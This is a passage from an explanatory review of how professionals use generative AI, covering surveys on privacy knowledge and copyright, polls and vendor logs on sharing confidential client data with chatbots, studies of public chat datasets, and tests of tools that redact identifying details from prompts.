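According to earlier research summarised in *Where Does the Human End?* (2026), artists have responded to AI by refusing it, making limited use of it as an assistant, and negotiating over consent and credit. The precautions professionals take, or could take, differ in which of the four worries they address.

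| Precaution | Complicity | Copying a stranger | Ownership | Upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI for early ideas only | No | Partly | Mostly | No |
| Substantial human reworking | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Leaving artists' names out of prompts | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Tools trained on licensed material | Mostly | Partly | No | No |
| Crediting the original artists | Partly | No | No | No |
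| Refusing to use AI | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly |

All the designers Li and colleagues interviewed thought AI could help with early ideas. A person who then draws the final design has a good claim to own it. But a distinctive element of the AI sketch can remain in the finished work, and the prompt may already contain the client's confidential brief.

Professionals rework AI output mainly because it isn't good enough. The designers said it still needed significant human input, and developers often had to adapt code to their projects. As a side effect, reworking gives designers contributions of their own to claim. It is a less reliable defense against an infringement claim, because copyright also covers derivative works and an altered copy may still infringe.

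Avoiding named artists' styles in prompts is mainly a courtesy, because copyright does not protect style. Designers told Li and colleagues that the creators of art styles deserve credit, and someone who believes this has reason not to request an imitation. Leaving out the artist's name may make a close copy of a particular picture less likely, but a model can reproduce memorised material without it.

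Designers and artists interviewed by Kyi and colleagues preferred tools trained on licensed or public domain images, such as Adobe Firefly, to avoid legal and ethical trouble. *Dream machine* (2026), a book that argues for such tools, also cites Getty Images, which trained its iStock generator only on its own licensed library and pays royalties to contributors. A licence can still fall short of the consent creative workers want, because people may have signed it before such tools existed, and Kyi and colleagues argue that nobody can meaningfully consent to unspecified future uses. Licensed training data also doesn't protect what users upload, which explains why one designer may choose Adobe for safety while another leaves it.

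Crediting creators is hard because users usually can't see which works shaped an output. Two designers suggested that blockchain, a shared record that is difficult to alter, could trace work back to its creators. But some of the people Kyi and colleagues interviewed didn't want credit, because they thought they weren't famous enough for it to matter or that it belonged to their employer. Others didn't want their names attached to output they couldn't control, such as far-right images. Credit would matter more to a communications worker at Argonne, who felt that an AI-generated publication had plagiarised her ideas. Copyright probably wouldn't have helped her, because it doesn't protect ideas.

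Refusing to use generative AI addresses the most concerns, and some open-source projects prohibit its use for code. Refusing is easier for freelancers who can choose their clients. One illustrator said that many clients came partly because of the illustrator's decision not to use AI. Employees have less choice, and one reported a former boss saying that staff who wanted a future in the company needed to embrace AI. Clients also may not believe that a professional has avoided AI. One artist who had seen others falsely accused of using AI now records the making of most pieces as proof.

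## Surveys of worry, knowledge and rule-breaking

Surveys reach many more people than interviews, but they ask everyone the same short questions, and small differences in those questions can change the results a great deal. Two detailed academic surveys were done in the same few weeks of early 2024. One tested what workers knew about how ChatGPT handles data, and the other asked software developers about copyright. The polls in which workers admit to sharing confidential information are more recent, but security companies ran or sponsored most of them.

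### What ChatGPT users knew

*Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT for work. It was published in August 2026, but the researchers collected the answers in early 2024, when ChatGPT Enterprise had been on sale for five months and the Team plan for less than one month. Few employers had a business account then, and the researchers did not record which kind of account people used.

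A third of the participants worked in IT and technology, and more than three quarters were under 35. Only 14 worked in healthcare or pharmaceuticals, and any lawyers would have been counted under "other". The results therefore describe young office workers better than they describe people in professions with a strict duty of confidentiality.

To measure knowledge, the team wrote 11 statements based on OpenAI's privacy policy and asked participants to mark each one true, wrong or unsure. The average score was 36%, or about four of the 11. Guessing true or wrong every time would give a score of about 50%, but the team counted "unsure" as an error. The low score therefore combines people who believed something false with people who knew they were unsure, and the second group is probably less likely to be careless with a client's file.

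According to the paper, 90% wrongly believed that OpenAI guaranteed to anonymise personal information, when OpenAI's policy stated only that it might. Fewer people held this belief if the 90% includes those who answered "unsure". Anyone who did hold it had little reason to remove a patient's name from a prompt, since they thought OpenAI would do so.

In addition, 84% wrongly thought that OpenAI claimed to ensure the security of online communication channels. This error matters less, because the statement tested knowledge of what the policy explicitly promised, not whether the connection was secure. Some other statements were hard to judge even for a well-informed reader. One combined the claim that ChatGPT trains on what people enter with the claim that this indirectly makes the material accessible to other users. A person could accept the first claim and reasonably doubt the second.

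Of the 224 participants, 103 said their employer had a policy on using ChatGPT. The other 121 had no policy or didn't know of one. The most common rule, which 47 people reported, was to anonymise whatever they entered. Forty-three said their employer prohibited personal information in prompts, and 41 could use ChatGPT only for documents up to a certain level of confidentiality. Only 12 had to complete training or an awareness session first.

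People with a policy got 39% of the statements right, compared with 34% for the rest, a difference of about half a statement. Nirschl and colleagues write that policies enhance knowledge, but they measured everyone only once, so they can't tell which came first. They acknowledge that employers who already care about privacy may have both more policies and better-informed staff. The influence could also run the other way, since someone who follows privacy issues is more likely to notice that their employer has a policy.

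### Whether worried people use ChatGPT less

The team also examined whether privacy worries change how people use ChatGPT. They used a path model, a statistical method that estimates several relationships at once. The presumed causes were workplace policies, worry and knowledge. The presumed effects were how often people used ChatGPT at work and for how many kinds of task, such as translation, e-mail or coding.

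The coefficient on each arrow shows how many standard deviations the effect changes when the cause rises by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. A coefficient of -1 would mean that worry and use moved in exactly opposite directions, and 0 would mean no relationship.

Among people without a workplace policy, those who worried more used ChatGPT slightly less, but the very worried still used it. The coefficient from worry to frequency of use was -.23, and from worry to the number of tasks it was -.26. Someone about 0.8 points more worried on the five-point scale used ChatGPT roughly a quarter of a step less often, on a four-step scale from "less than once a week" to "daily", and used it for about 0.3 fewer tasks. Among people whose employer had a policy, there was no significant relationship between worry and use.

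Nirschl and colleagues conclude that people follow a policy when they have one and rely on their own judgement when they have no guidance. This is plausible, and it fits the public defenders who were wary of AI but used the tools their offices had approved. But the difference between the two groups is uncertain. If worry had the same effect in both, chance alone would produce a gap this wide about one time in ten for frequency and one time in five for the number of tasks.

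A bigger problem for studying client confidentiality is that all six statements on the worry scale are about the respondent's own information, for example whether companies collect too much of it. A therapist may be relaxed about her own data and very strict about her clients', or the reverse. The study also measured how much people used ChatGPT, but not what they put into it. An accountant who uploads one client's accounts a month exposes client information, even if she uses ChatGPT far less than a colleague who only asks it about tax rules. Everyone in the sample used ChatGPT, so the survey missed people who avoided it entirely because they were worried.

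The main model, which covers all 224 participants, also missed four of the five thresholds the team set for how well it should fit the data. Two were near misses, such as .96 against a minimum of .97, but another score was .81 against the same minimum. This weakens the findings that rest on the main model, including the claim that policies encourage people to use ChatGPT for more tasks. People with a policy did use it for more kinds of task (3.3 on average, compared with 2.7), but employers whose staff already use ChatGPT widely also have more reason to write a policy. The fit measures cannot test the separate models for people with and without a policy, because those models are built so that they always match the data exactly.

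### What developers think about copyright

Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2025) surveyed 574 software developers over six weeks from 21 January 2024 for *Developer Perspectives on Licensing and Copyright Issues Arising from Generative AI*. They e-mailed 30,659 users of GitHub, a site where developers share code, who had shown an interest in AI coding projects. Fewer than 2% gave a usable reply. Respondents came from 73 countries, and just under a third were in the United States. The researchers acknowledge that the sample may contain too many enthusiasts, since 497 of the 574 already used AI in their work.

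The survey included questions on whether AI coding tools raise copyright problems or create legal risks for the respondent's organisation, and whether developers whose code is copied deserve payment or credit. It also covered how people would feel if someone trained a model on their code without permission, and who owns the code that AI produces.

About half (51%) of the 554 developers who were familiar with AI coding expected current lawsuits to limit the use of these tools, and 30% did not. Of the 57 who knew about the tools but didn't use them, eight mentioned legal risk and six were reluctant to send sensitive information to a remote server. So the fear of being sued, which some developers at GitHub and Microsoft also expressed, rarely seems to have stopped the surveyed developers from using AI. It mattered more to employers. Thirty-two developers said their organisation did not allow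 AI for coding, and 12 of them attributed this to the risk to sensitive or proprietary information and ten to legal concerns.

Developers were also much calmer about AI training than the visual artists in the previous section. When asked how they would feel if their code had been used for training without permission, 41% said neither pleased nor displeased. The written comments suggest that their feelings depend on the code. Open-source contributors were often happy to have helped, and some compared AI to the copying that developers have always done. People who write code for an employer objected to training more as a breach of confidentiality than as a copyright matter, because their code might contain passwords or reveal how a product works.

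On ownership, respondents could choose more than one answer:

- 44% said AI-generated code belongs to nobody.
- 36% said it belongs to the person who wrote the prompt, or to that person's employer.
- 28% said it belongs to the people whose work the provider used for training.
- 9% said it belongs to the creators of the model.

Only 10% were unsure or had no opinion, and 75% were confident or very confident in their answer, but just 12% had received any formal training on copyright or the legal implications of these tools. The researchers couldn't mark the answers right or wrong, because courts had not settled the question and some respondents were clearly describing what would be fair. But the two most popular answers can't both be correct statements of law for the same piece of code, so many of these developers were more confident than they should have been.

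Several of those who thought the user should own the code argued that AI only produces a rough draft, which the developer must correct and test. One said the issue would be harder if models could write large amounts of code that needed no editing. This argument for ownership gets weaker as the tools improve, so opinions may have shifted since early 2024. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 35 surveys about AI coding tools, most of which focused on productivity or single tasks. It cites earlier work showing that many practitioners remain unclear about copyright and licensing.

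The developers foresaw legal trouble, but their habits were less careful than that might suggest. Only 11% of those who used AI always read the full terms of service, and 26% never skimmed them. Of the 445 whose organisation allowed AI at least partly, 19% knew of any process for recording where they had used it. If someone complained about copied code, most of these organisations would probably struggle to identify which lines came from a model.

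Stalnaker and colleagues followed up with seven interviews, which help to explain the habits. One developer said that the company's legal department had authorised the tools, so licensing was "kind of their problem". The same developer thought that not tracking which lines were AI-generated might be an advantage, because the law can punish deliberate infringement more severely than accidental infringement. Two interviewees searched sites such as GitHub or Stack Overflow to see whether the code had come from somewhere else, though one pointed out that such a search can't find code that was never public. Five of the seven thought that legal action over improper use was unlikely. Seven people are too few to generalise from, but for any of these reasons someone could take a risk seriously in principle and still do little about it.

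Client data received less attention. Asked an open question about other legal problems, 33 respondents mentioned leaks of information and 15 mentioned data privacy, together less than a tenth of the sample. People answer open questions with what comes to mind, so the rest may also have been concerned. Most developers (77%) also said they would be indifferent or even pleased if someone reused their prompts without permission, though they were presumably thinking of the wording and not of a prompt containing a customer's code.

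### How many people admit to sharing confidential information

The best-known figure on this subject comes from an annual poll by CybSafe, which sells software for managing security risks among staff, and the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit. In May 2025, 43% of those asked said yes to the question, "Have you ever shared sensitive work information with AI tools without your employer's knowledge?"

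CybSafe's *Oh, Behave! The Annual Cybersecurity Attitudes and Behaviors Report 2025-2026* (2025) reports a poll of 7,000 people in seven countries. Of the 2,521 who used AI at work, 1,074 (43%) admitted sharing sensitive information with AI tools. They make up 15% of the whole sample. News coverage often applied the 43% to workers in general. ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools*, for example, does so in its title, and gives the sample as 6,500 people.

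Of those 1,074 people, half said they had shared internal company documents, 44% customer or client data, and 34% proprietary code or other information about software development. Those who had shared customer or client data amount to about 19% of the people who used AI at work. This is less than half the headline figure, and it matters most for client confidentiality.

Other polls have asked different questions:

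- Cybernews, an online publication, surveyed 1,003 employed adults in the United States in August 2025. MarketingProfs reports that 59% used AI tools their employer hadn't approved, and that three quarters of those people said they "may have shared" potentially sensitive information with them.
- Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), from a company that sells login and access software, asked which types of information people had shared with an AI tool or agent. Confidential company documents came to 29%, HR-related information to 36%, and login credentials and passwords to 16%.
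- Neon Cyber's *Quantifying Shadow AI Risk in the Browser*, also from a security company, surveyed 227 American knowledge workers who used AI at work in May 2026. In the previous three months, 68.7% had pasted "internal, sensitive, or regulated data" into AI tools.

Polls by TELUS Digital and Anagram found 57% and 58%. CybSafe and the National Cybersecurity Alliance have asked their question more than once, and the result was 38% in CybSafe's *Almost 40% of workers share sensitive information with AI tools* (2024) and 32% in the Alliance's *Oh Behave! The 2026 Cybersecurity Attitudes And Behaviors Report* (2026).

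| Poll | Who the figure describes | What they had shared | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CybSafe, 2025 | People who use AI at work, seven countries | Customer or client data, without the employer's knowledge | 19% |
| Okta, 2026 | Employees | Confidential company documents | 29% |
| National Cybersecurity Alliance, 2026 | People who use AI at work, five countries | Sensitive company information, without the employer's knowledge | 32% |
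| CybSafe, 2025 | People who use AI at work, seven countries | Sensitive work information, without the employer's knowledge | 43% |
| Cybernews, 2025 | Employed adults, United States | Potentially sensitive information, possibly, with unapproved tools | 44% |
| Neon Cyber, 2026 | Knowledge workers who use AI at work, United States | Internal, sensitive or regulated data, in the past three months | 69% |

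The Cybernews figure in the table is three quarters of 59%, which makes it a share of all the workers polled, not just of those who used unapproved tools.

These figures don't necessarily contradict each other. Neon Cyber's category includes anything internal, which could be a team meeting agenda, and it includes people whose employer knew and approved. Okta's question didn't ask about permission, and it gave Microsoft Copilot, which many employers supply, as an example of an AI agent. Okta says that such sharing is "not inherently negative". People could say yes to the Cybernews wording, "may have shared", even if they weren't sure.

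Comparing different polls can't show how much the wording of a question affects the results, because the respondents and sponsors also differ. The 2025 CybSafe poll allows a cleaner comparison because it asked the same people about both sensitive information in general and client data. The share was 43% for the first and 19% for the second. Answers to the same question also varied by group, from 20% among baby boomers to 48% among millennials and Gen Z, and the share in India was 55%. Two polls could therefore ask the same question and get very different results if their respondents differed in age or country.

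The sponsor's influence is harder to measure. A company that sells protection against leaks benefits from a high number and chooses the question, the sample and the headline, though that doesn't make the answers false. CybSafe publishes its question and the number of people who answered it, so readers can calculate that 43% of workplace AI users was 15% of the full sample.

The changes from year to year are also difficult to interpret, partly because the poll covered different countries each year. The 2024 poll included Canada and New Zealand, according to BetaNews' *38 percent of workers share sensitive data without permission* (2024). Brazil and Mexico replaced them in 2025, and the 2026 poll covered only the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Brazil and Singapore. CybSafe's 2025 report implies that 35% of people used AI in 2024, but the National Cybersecurity Alliance gave 44% in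 its press release.

The figure fell from 43% to 32% even though India, where the 2025 figure was unusually high, probably made up a larger part of the 2026 sample. Workers may have become more careful, or more employers may now approve AI tools, so that pasting the same contract no longer happens "without the employer's knowledge". The client might see little difference between approved and unapproved use, unless the approved tool came with stricter terms.

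All of these polls also depend on people recognising what is sensitive. Someone who deletes a client's name and thinks that is enough will honestly report sharing nothing sensitive, even if the remaining details identify the client. A worker who has just had good training may be more likely to report sharing sensitive information than an untrained colleague who shares more of it. Embarrassment and fear of the employer probably also lower the figures, while vague categories raise them, and nobody can tell from the polls alone which effect is larger.

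### The gap between worry and behaviour

Many people say they worry about AI and privacy, and many admit to sharing things they shouldn't, but this doesn't mean the worry is insincere. In the 2025 poll, 63% were concerned about AI-related cybercrime, which involves criminals using AI, not what a provider does with a pasted contract. The question also went to all 7,000 participants, including those who never used AI at work, so the percentages for worry and sharing don't show that the same people do both.

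The study by Nirschl and colleagues measured worry and ChatGPT use in the same people. The average worry score was 3.88 out of 5, and 57% of participants used ChatGPT for work several times a week or daily. Nirschl and colleagues relate this to the "privacy paradox", the finding that people often express concern about privacy and then act against it. People may do this because they think bad outcomes happen to others, or because they care more about an immediate benefit than a distant risk. The study found only a mild version of the paradox, since more worried participants used ChatGPT somewhat less, at least where no policy existed.

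Research on personal privacy is about people who carry the risk of sharing their own information. A consultant who pastes a client's contract into an AI tool saves an hour, while the client carries most of the risk and may never hear about it. Someone can be very protective of their own data and still share a client's, which is another reason a scale about personal privacy is a poor guide to how people treat their clients' secrets.

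"Rule-breaking" is also too strong a word for some of what people admit. In the 2026 poll, 43% of people who used AI at work said their employer hadn't clearly explained what they could share, and 56% of all AI users had received no training on security or privacy. In the Cybernews survey, 57% said their direct manager knew about and supported their use of unapproved tools. Executives and senior managers were the most likely to use such tools themselves. Junior staff could reasonably conclude that the official list of approved tools doesn't matter much.

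This distinguishes AI from the other security habits in the same poll. CybSafe's page for *Oh, Behave! The Annual Cybersecurity Attitudes and Behaviors Report 2026-2027* (Dobrontei, 2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap". For example, 21% of people know how to create a strong password but don't. With AI, a large share of workers may lack the knowledge. Better training would help someone who thinks that OpenAI anonymises every prompt, but it would help much less with someone who knows the rule but has a deadline and a manager who approves.

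The lack of a workplace policy only partly excuses an employee. Therapists and lawyers owe their clients confidentiality whether or not an employer has explained how it applies to chatbots, and a manager's approval doesn't replace the client's consent. Measuring how often professionals knowingly break these duties would require asking the same people what they shared, which account they used, and whether they believed at the time that it was allowed. None of these polls combines all three questions. Records of prompts can show what people shared without relying on their memory or honesty.

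## Records of what professionals put into AI systems

Some staff at two small newsrooms used AI through a free chatbot run by researchers, who published the conversations in a collection called WildChat. The chatbot gave people access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models that newer ones have since replaced, and in return users agreed to share their chats. *Developing Story* (Brigham, Gao and colleagues, 2024) matched 78 of these conversations to 111 published articles. The case is old and covers only two outlets, but it is a rare record of both what professionals typed and what they did with the output.

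The team first used software to detect personal details and kept about 5,000 exchanges from conversations that contained at least four kinds. Reading these by hand, they noticed people writing news articles for a local outlet in southern California and another in a small Mediterranean country. They then searched all 650,000 conversations for place names linked to the two outlets, and searched the outlets' websites for articles that closely resembled the chatbot's drafts. The dates support the matches, since most of the Californian articles appeared the day after the chat and most of the Mediterranean ones appeared the same day.

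The matched conversations contained 182 pieces of source material. At least 33 (18%) were articles from other news organisations, since the team counted outside material only when they found the exact wording online. One user told the chatbot to write a new article based on a rival's article and "do not make it obvious you are taking information from them", but to give credit for very sensitive information.

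Another 16 pieces (9%) were interviews, which Brigham and colleagues describe as potentially private conversations. Most contained nothing sensitive, and people usually expect their interviews to be published, so the 9% does not measure how often confidences were broken. But in one case, a journalist pasted in a complete WhatsApp conversation that included a source's phone number and details about the source's children, including their health. The journalist had accepted WildChat's terms, but the researchers saw no sign that the source knew the conversation was being shared. It went to the provider and into a public dataset, which the maintainers cleaned up after Brigham and colleagues alerted them.

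The median overlap between the chatbot's drafts and the published articles was 0.62. To calculate this score, called ROUGE-L recall, the team found the longest sequence of words that appeared in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, and divided its length by the length of the draft. For a 300-word draft, a score of 0.62 means that 186 of its words appear in the article in the same order. If the journalist added reporting and the article ran to 600 words, those 186 words would make up 31% of it, so the score isn't the share of the article that AI wrote.

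Brigham and colleagues take the score of 0.62 as a sign of limited editing. Their search method probably raised the score, since an article that a journalist had thoroughly rewritten would have been hard to match to its draft. A journalist could also check every fact and change few words. The score doesn't compare the published article's wording with that of the rival's original, which is the more important comparison for copyright.

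### ShareGPT and WildChat

Other researchers have used public collections of chats to study what people in general disclose. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) analysed ShareGPT, a set of 50,496 ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to March 2023. Users had saved the conversations with a browser extension for sharing chats, but may not have expected the public to see them. The team read 200 conversations and found personal details in 106.

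The 53% figure applies only to the 200 sampled conversations, not to the whole collection. The team wanted varied examples of disclosure, so they drew all 200 from the roughly 30,000 conversations that detection software had flagged, and deliberately took more from the 7,000 with the most flags. If 53% of all the flagged conversations contained personal details, that would be about 16,000, or just under a third of the whole collection. The true share could be lower, because the sample favoured heavily flagged conversations, or higher, because the software missed some cases.

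In one of the study's examples, a user who claimed to be an attorney shared client information and asked for help with an opening statement. Another asked about the risks of a medicine for a patient with a particular diagnosis. People often pasted in whole tables of data for analysis, and one left two phone numbers in code they wanted fixed, although the fix didn't require them. The researchers found that users often disclosed other people's information when a task involved clients, colleagues or friends. The researchers could not check who the users were, so the person who claimed to be an attorney may have been a law student with an invented case.

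Some people did take precautions. One user who wanted help with patient messages had replaced every name with a placeholder.

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) used a broader sample of 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, with only one per IP address so that a few heavy users would not dominate. A commercial detector found personal details in more than 70% of the conversations, even though WildChat's creators had already tried to remove such details. Almost 15% touched on a sensitive subject that these detectors don't look for, such as drug use or sexual preferences.

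The 70% figure is a poor estimate of how often people expose a client. Most of the detected items were names of people and organisations, and many WildChat users were writing stories, so some of the people were fictional. The detector also mistook pieces of code for web addresses. Every string it labelled as an international bank account number was something else, usually an access key for an online service, which can be just as damaging to reveal.

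The detector also missed important business information. In one prompt, the user reported that the other side in a negotiation had agreed to 1.75 instead of 2.00. The software detected the first names but not the terms of the deal, which a client would probably care about more. The team had also planned to count quoted emails and messages, the category closest to client correspondence, but dropped it because the automatic labels were wrong too often.

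WildChat has its own bias. People may have chosen it to hide their activity from OpenAI, and according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), heavy users dominate it more than they do a random sample of chats from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. The newer version, with 4.8 million conversations, has huge unexplained spikes in activity, so the analysis in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) stops at the end of August 2024.

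In a more recent study, *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) paid more than a thousand volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their entire ChatGPT histories. An AI model found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages, and a quarter of those messages concerned jobs or education. The 34.5% figure is a share of single messages, not whole conversations, so it doesn't show that people have become more careful since WildChat. It also mainly reflects what users revealed about themselves.

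*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined ChatGPT logs and found 632 conversations, about one in 280, with direct clinical identifiers such as patient numbers. This count, too, would include both a nurse who pasted in a patient's record and a patient who pasted in their own, although only the nurse has a professional duty to keep the record confidential.

### What monitoring software detects

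Employers can watch their staff more closely than researchers can, and some install a browser extension that records what employees paste, type or upload and checks it for sensitive data. Traditional software for detecting sensitive data looks for exact matches with known files, patterns such as card numbers, and words on a list, according to Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026). These methods can miss a secret that someone paraphrases or spreads over several prompts.

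The companies that publish figures from these logs sell protection against the problem they measure, as do most sponsors of the polls on sharing confidential information. LayerX, for example, advises employers to monitor AI use in the browser, where its own product works.

LayerX, Cyberhaven and Harmonic Security report very different rates of sensitive data in employees' use of AI. LayerX's *State of AI Usage Report 2026* (2026) found sensitive data in 6.48% of employees' AI conversations. Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026), which covers 222 companies, found it in 39.7% of interactions with AI tools. Harmonic Security's *GenAI Data Exposure* (2025) found it in 4.37% of prompts and nearly 22% of uploaded files between April and June 2025. LayerX's *Enterprise AI and SaaS Data Security Report 2025* (2025) gives a higher figure for files, 40%.

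| Source | What the company counted | Share with sensitive data |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic Security, 2025 | Prompts | 4.37% |
| LayerX, 2026 | Conversations | 6.48% |
| Cyberhaven, 2026 | Interactions, including prompts and pastes | 39.7% |
| Harmonic Security, 2025 | Uploaded files | Nearly 22% |
| LayerX, 2025 | Uploaded files | 40% |

Cyberhaven's figure is six times LayerX's, probably mainly because the two companies define sensitive data differently. Cyberhaven counts whatever each customer's own rules mark as sensitive, which can include source code, research and internal project data, and it leaves out customers that mark everything. LayerX divides its total into personal, financial, and IT and security data. The difference in units can't easily explain the gap, because an average LayerX conversation contains five prompts, which gives several chances to find something sensitive.

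Neither LayerX's nor Cyberhaven's definition fits client confidentiality well. LayerX counts employee names and email addresses as personal data, so it could flag an employee who asks AI to polish a message to a colleague. It might not flag a client's pricing strategy that names nobody. Cyberhaven's approach can capture that strategy, but only if the employer has written a suitable rule. Two companies can also label the same document differently.

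The logs are more informative about which accounts people use. LayerX found that 47% of conversations used personal identities. Of the rest, 14% used a work email address with a personal licence. Together, these two groups make up about 55% of all conversations. Employees who sign in with a work address on a personal licence may wrongly believe that their employer's contract applies.

Akamai published the same 47% in August 2026, but it had bought LayerX and was using LayerX's data, so this isn't independent confirmation. Akamai also states that providers were training models on text entered under those personal licences. This claim goes too far, because a work email address and a personal licence don't show whether the user had opted out of training.

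Other companies' logs suggest less use of personal accounts. Cyberhaven found that 32% of ChatGPT use was through personal accounts, compared with 62% of ChatGPT conversations in LayerX's data. Harmonic Security analysed 22.4 million prompts from 2025 and found that personal or free accounts were involved in 17% of data exposures, according to Security Boulevard's *Massive Amounts of Sensitive Data Being Shared with GenAI Tools* (2026). Because that figure covers only data exposures, it can't be compared directly with the other two. The companies also have different customers, and an employer that buys monitoring software may be stricter than average, or may have bought it because it already had a problem.

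### Where the 77% comes from

LayerX's 2025 report states that 45% of employees used AI tools and that 77% pasted data into them. The widely repeated claim that 77% of employees leak company secrets to ChatGPT goes back to this report, which contains no such finding. The report applies the 77% to "users" in one place and "employees" in others, but it can't be a share of all employees if fewer than half of them used AI.

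The 77% figure probably means the share of AI users who pasted something into it. In a company with 1,000 employees, 450 would use AI and about 347 of them, or 35% of the workforce, would paste something into it. The pasted text could be anything from a client's contract to a paragraph from a public website.

LayerX's figure of 22% for pasting personal or payment card data is also ambiguous. If it means 22% of the people who paste, that is about 76 of the 1,000 employees. TechRadar's *Watch out* takes it to mean 22% of AI users, which would be 99. So around 8% to 10% of employees pasted data that the software classed as personal or card data. That is serious in a large company, but far below 77%. The figure also leaves out trade secrets and other confidential material that contains neither kind of data.

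News coverage added to the confusion. *77% of Employees Leak Data via ChatGPT, Report Finds* (Underhill, 2025) reports that about 18% of employees paste data into AI tools, and that more than half of those pastes include corporate information. Both the 18% and the 35% calculated above contradict the article's headline. The 18% may be lower than the 35% because it covers a different period or group of customers.

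The claim then reached the OECD's database of AI incidents. According to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Widespread Corporate Data Leaks via ChatGPT Use by Employees*, 77% of employees paste "sensitive company data". The database classifies this as an incident in which harm has already happened, although LayerX measured pasting, not its consequences. A notice on the page warns that the content doesn't represent the OECD's official views.

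Another LayerX figure is easy to misread in a similar way. Right after a sentence about AI tools, the report's summary states that employees make 14 pastes a day through personal accounts, at least three of them containing sensitive data. Later, the report gives the numbers as 15 and four, and the four include pastes into office software and other online services as well as AI tools. The figures therefore don't show that the average employee pastes sensitive data into a chatbot three or four times a day.

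### Consent, contracts and harm

LayerX's logs don't contain all the information needed to judge whether a professional did anything wrong, although LayerX promises that the logs, unlike surveys, involve "no guesswork".

A log would not show whether the attorney's client had agreed to the use of ChatGPT. Some local outlets pay for the right to reuse other agencies' articles, and Brigham and colleagues could not see whether either newsroom had such a deal. Health records made up 1.9% of the data that employees in Cyberhaven's sample put into AI tools. Some may have gone to a system that a hospital had approved under a healthcare agreement, and some to a clinician's personal account. The monitoring software can show which account was used, but not whether the hospital's contract with the provider permits that use.

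None of these studies traced a prompt to a harmed client, so a high rate of sensitive prompts measures exposure rather than harm. Harm might come much later, for instance through a breach or a court order, or it might never come.

Company logs also miss use outside the monitored browser. If an employer blocks ChatGPT on work computers, a consultant can photograph a contract and upload it from a personal phone. The logs would then show fewer uploads even though the client's information was at greater risk.

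Like surveys, logs can also miss identifying information, because a case described without names may pass every automatic check even if the remaining details identify the client. The user who replaced patients' names with a placeholder had clearly thought about privacy, but other details in the user's messages could still have made the patients recognisable.

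## Tests of removing identifying details from prompts

Redaction is the one precaution professionals can take on their own, whatever type of account they use. Some of the lawyers and product managers in the interview studies already do it by hand, and free software can do it automatically. Tests published in 2026 suggest that redaction reliably hides phone numbers and e-mail addresses and hides most names, but that the remaining text often still reveals who a person is.

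### Removing a detail and putting it back

Suppose a lawyer's prompt contains the words "Dana Reed, a vet in Millbrook". The lawyer, or a program on the lawyer's computer, can change these words in four main ways before sending the prompt.

| Method | What the provider receives |
|---|---|
| Deletion | [REDACTED], a vet in [REDACTED] |
| Placeholders | PERSON_1, a vet in TOWN_1 |
| Generalisation | A client who works with animals in a small town |
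| False substitutes | Carol Finch, a vet in Ashby |

If someone deletes both names from a memo about a debt and leaves [REDACTED] in their place, the model can't tell who owes money to whom. Numbered placeholders keep the two people distinct. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück et al., 2026) reports that GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, gave much better answers with replacements that kept people and places distinct than with deletion. False substitutes read most naturally, but a false town may lead the model to apply the wrong local law, and an invented name may belong to a real person.

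Placeholders also let the lawyer get the real names back. The program keeps a list on the lawyer's computer that pairs each placeholder with the original, and uses it to fill in the names when the output arrives. The provider sees "PERSON_1 should write to PERSON_2 by Friday", while the lawyer sees the names. Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) built and tested a tool, described in *LLM-Redactor*, that keeps the list only in the computer's working memory and deletes it after each reply. If the program crashes, the names in that reply can't be restored, but the researchers prefer this to leaving a file on disk that reveals every name.

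Restoring the removed details works only if the model copies the placeholders accurately. In *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, Beskorovainyi (2026) had two models write summaries and reply letters from redacted documents. In UK English, Beskorovainyi's own tool restored at least 99% of the placeholders across 760 answers. In Russian, where surnames change their endings with the grammar, it correctly restored only 94.6% of the name placeholders. The test checked only whether each name reappeared, so a letter that swapped the two parties could have passed, and a lawyer would still need to proofread the output.

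### How software finds names and numbers

E-mail addresses, card numbers and phone numbers follow predictable patterns that a program can search for. Many card and identity numbers also contain a check digit calculated from the other digits, which helps the program ignore random strings of digits.

Names have no fixed format, so programs find them with named-entity recognition, which uses a model trained on text in which people have marked the names. The model uses context to distinguish the surname in "Ms Reed called" from the plant in "a reed bed". Presidio, a free program originally developed at Microsoft, combines name recognition with pattern matching, and researchers often compare other tools against it.

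Agyemang and colleagues tested both methods on invented documents. Patterns alone caught every e-mail address but missed every name of a person or organisation. With Presidio's name recognition added, 12% of people's names, 26% of organisations' names and 80% of employee numbers still got through. After the researchers added a pattern for the company's numbering format, no employee numbers got through. A law firm could probably add a pattern for its case numbers in a few minutes.

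Software that detects names can miss most of them in unfamiliar kinds of text. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test in which a model trained on one set of medical records found only 39% of the names in another hospital's nursing notes. Older tools that check words against lists of names found 97%. A clinic therefore can't rely on a published accuracy figure without testing the software on its own notes.

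Even a low error rate matters in a long document. A program that finds 97% of identifying details has about a 55% chance of missing at least one in a contract that contains 26, assuming the errors are independent. Beskorovainyi tested existing tools on 1,000 invented UK documents, including contracts, letters and medical summaries, with about 26 identifying details each. The best tool left at least one complete detail visible in 58% of the documents.

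Beskorovainyi's own tool did so in only 0.2%. But Beskorovainyi also wrote the program that generated the test documents, and had improved the tool using earlier batches of the program's output. Real documents would probably be harder for the tool.

### Facts that identify only in combination

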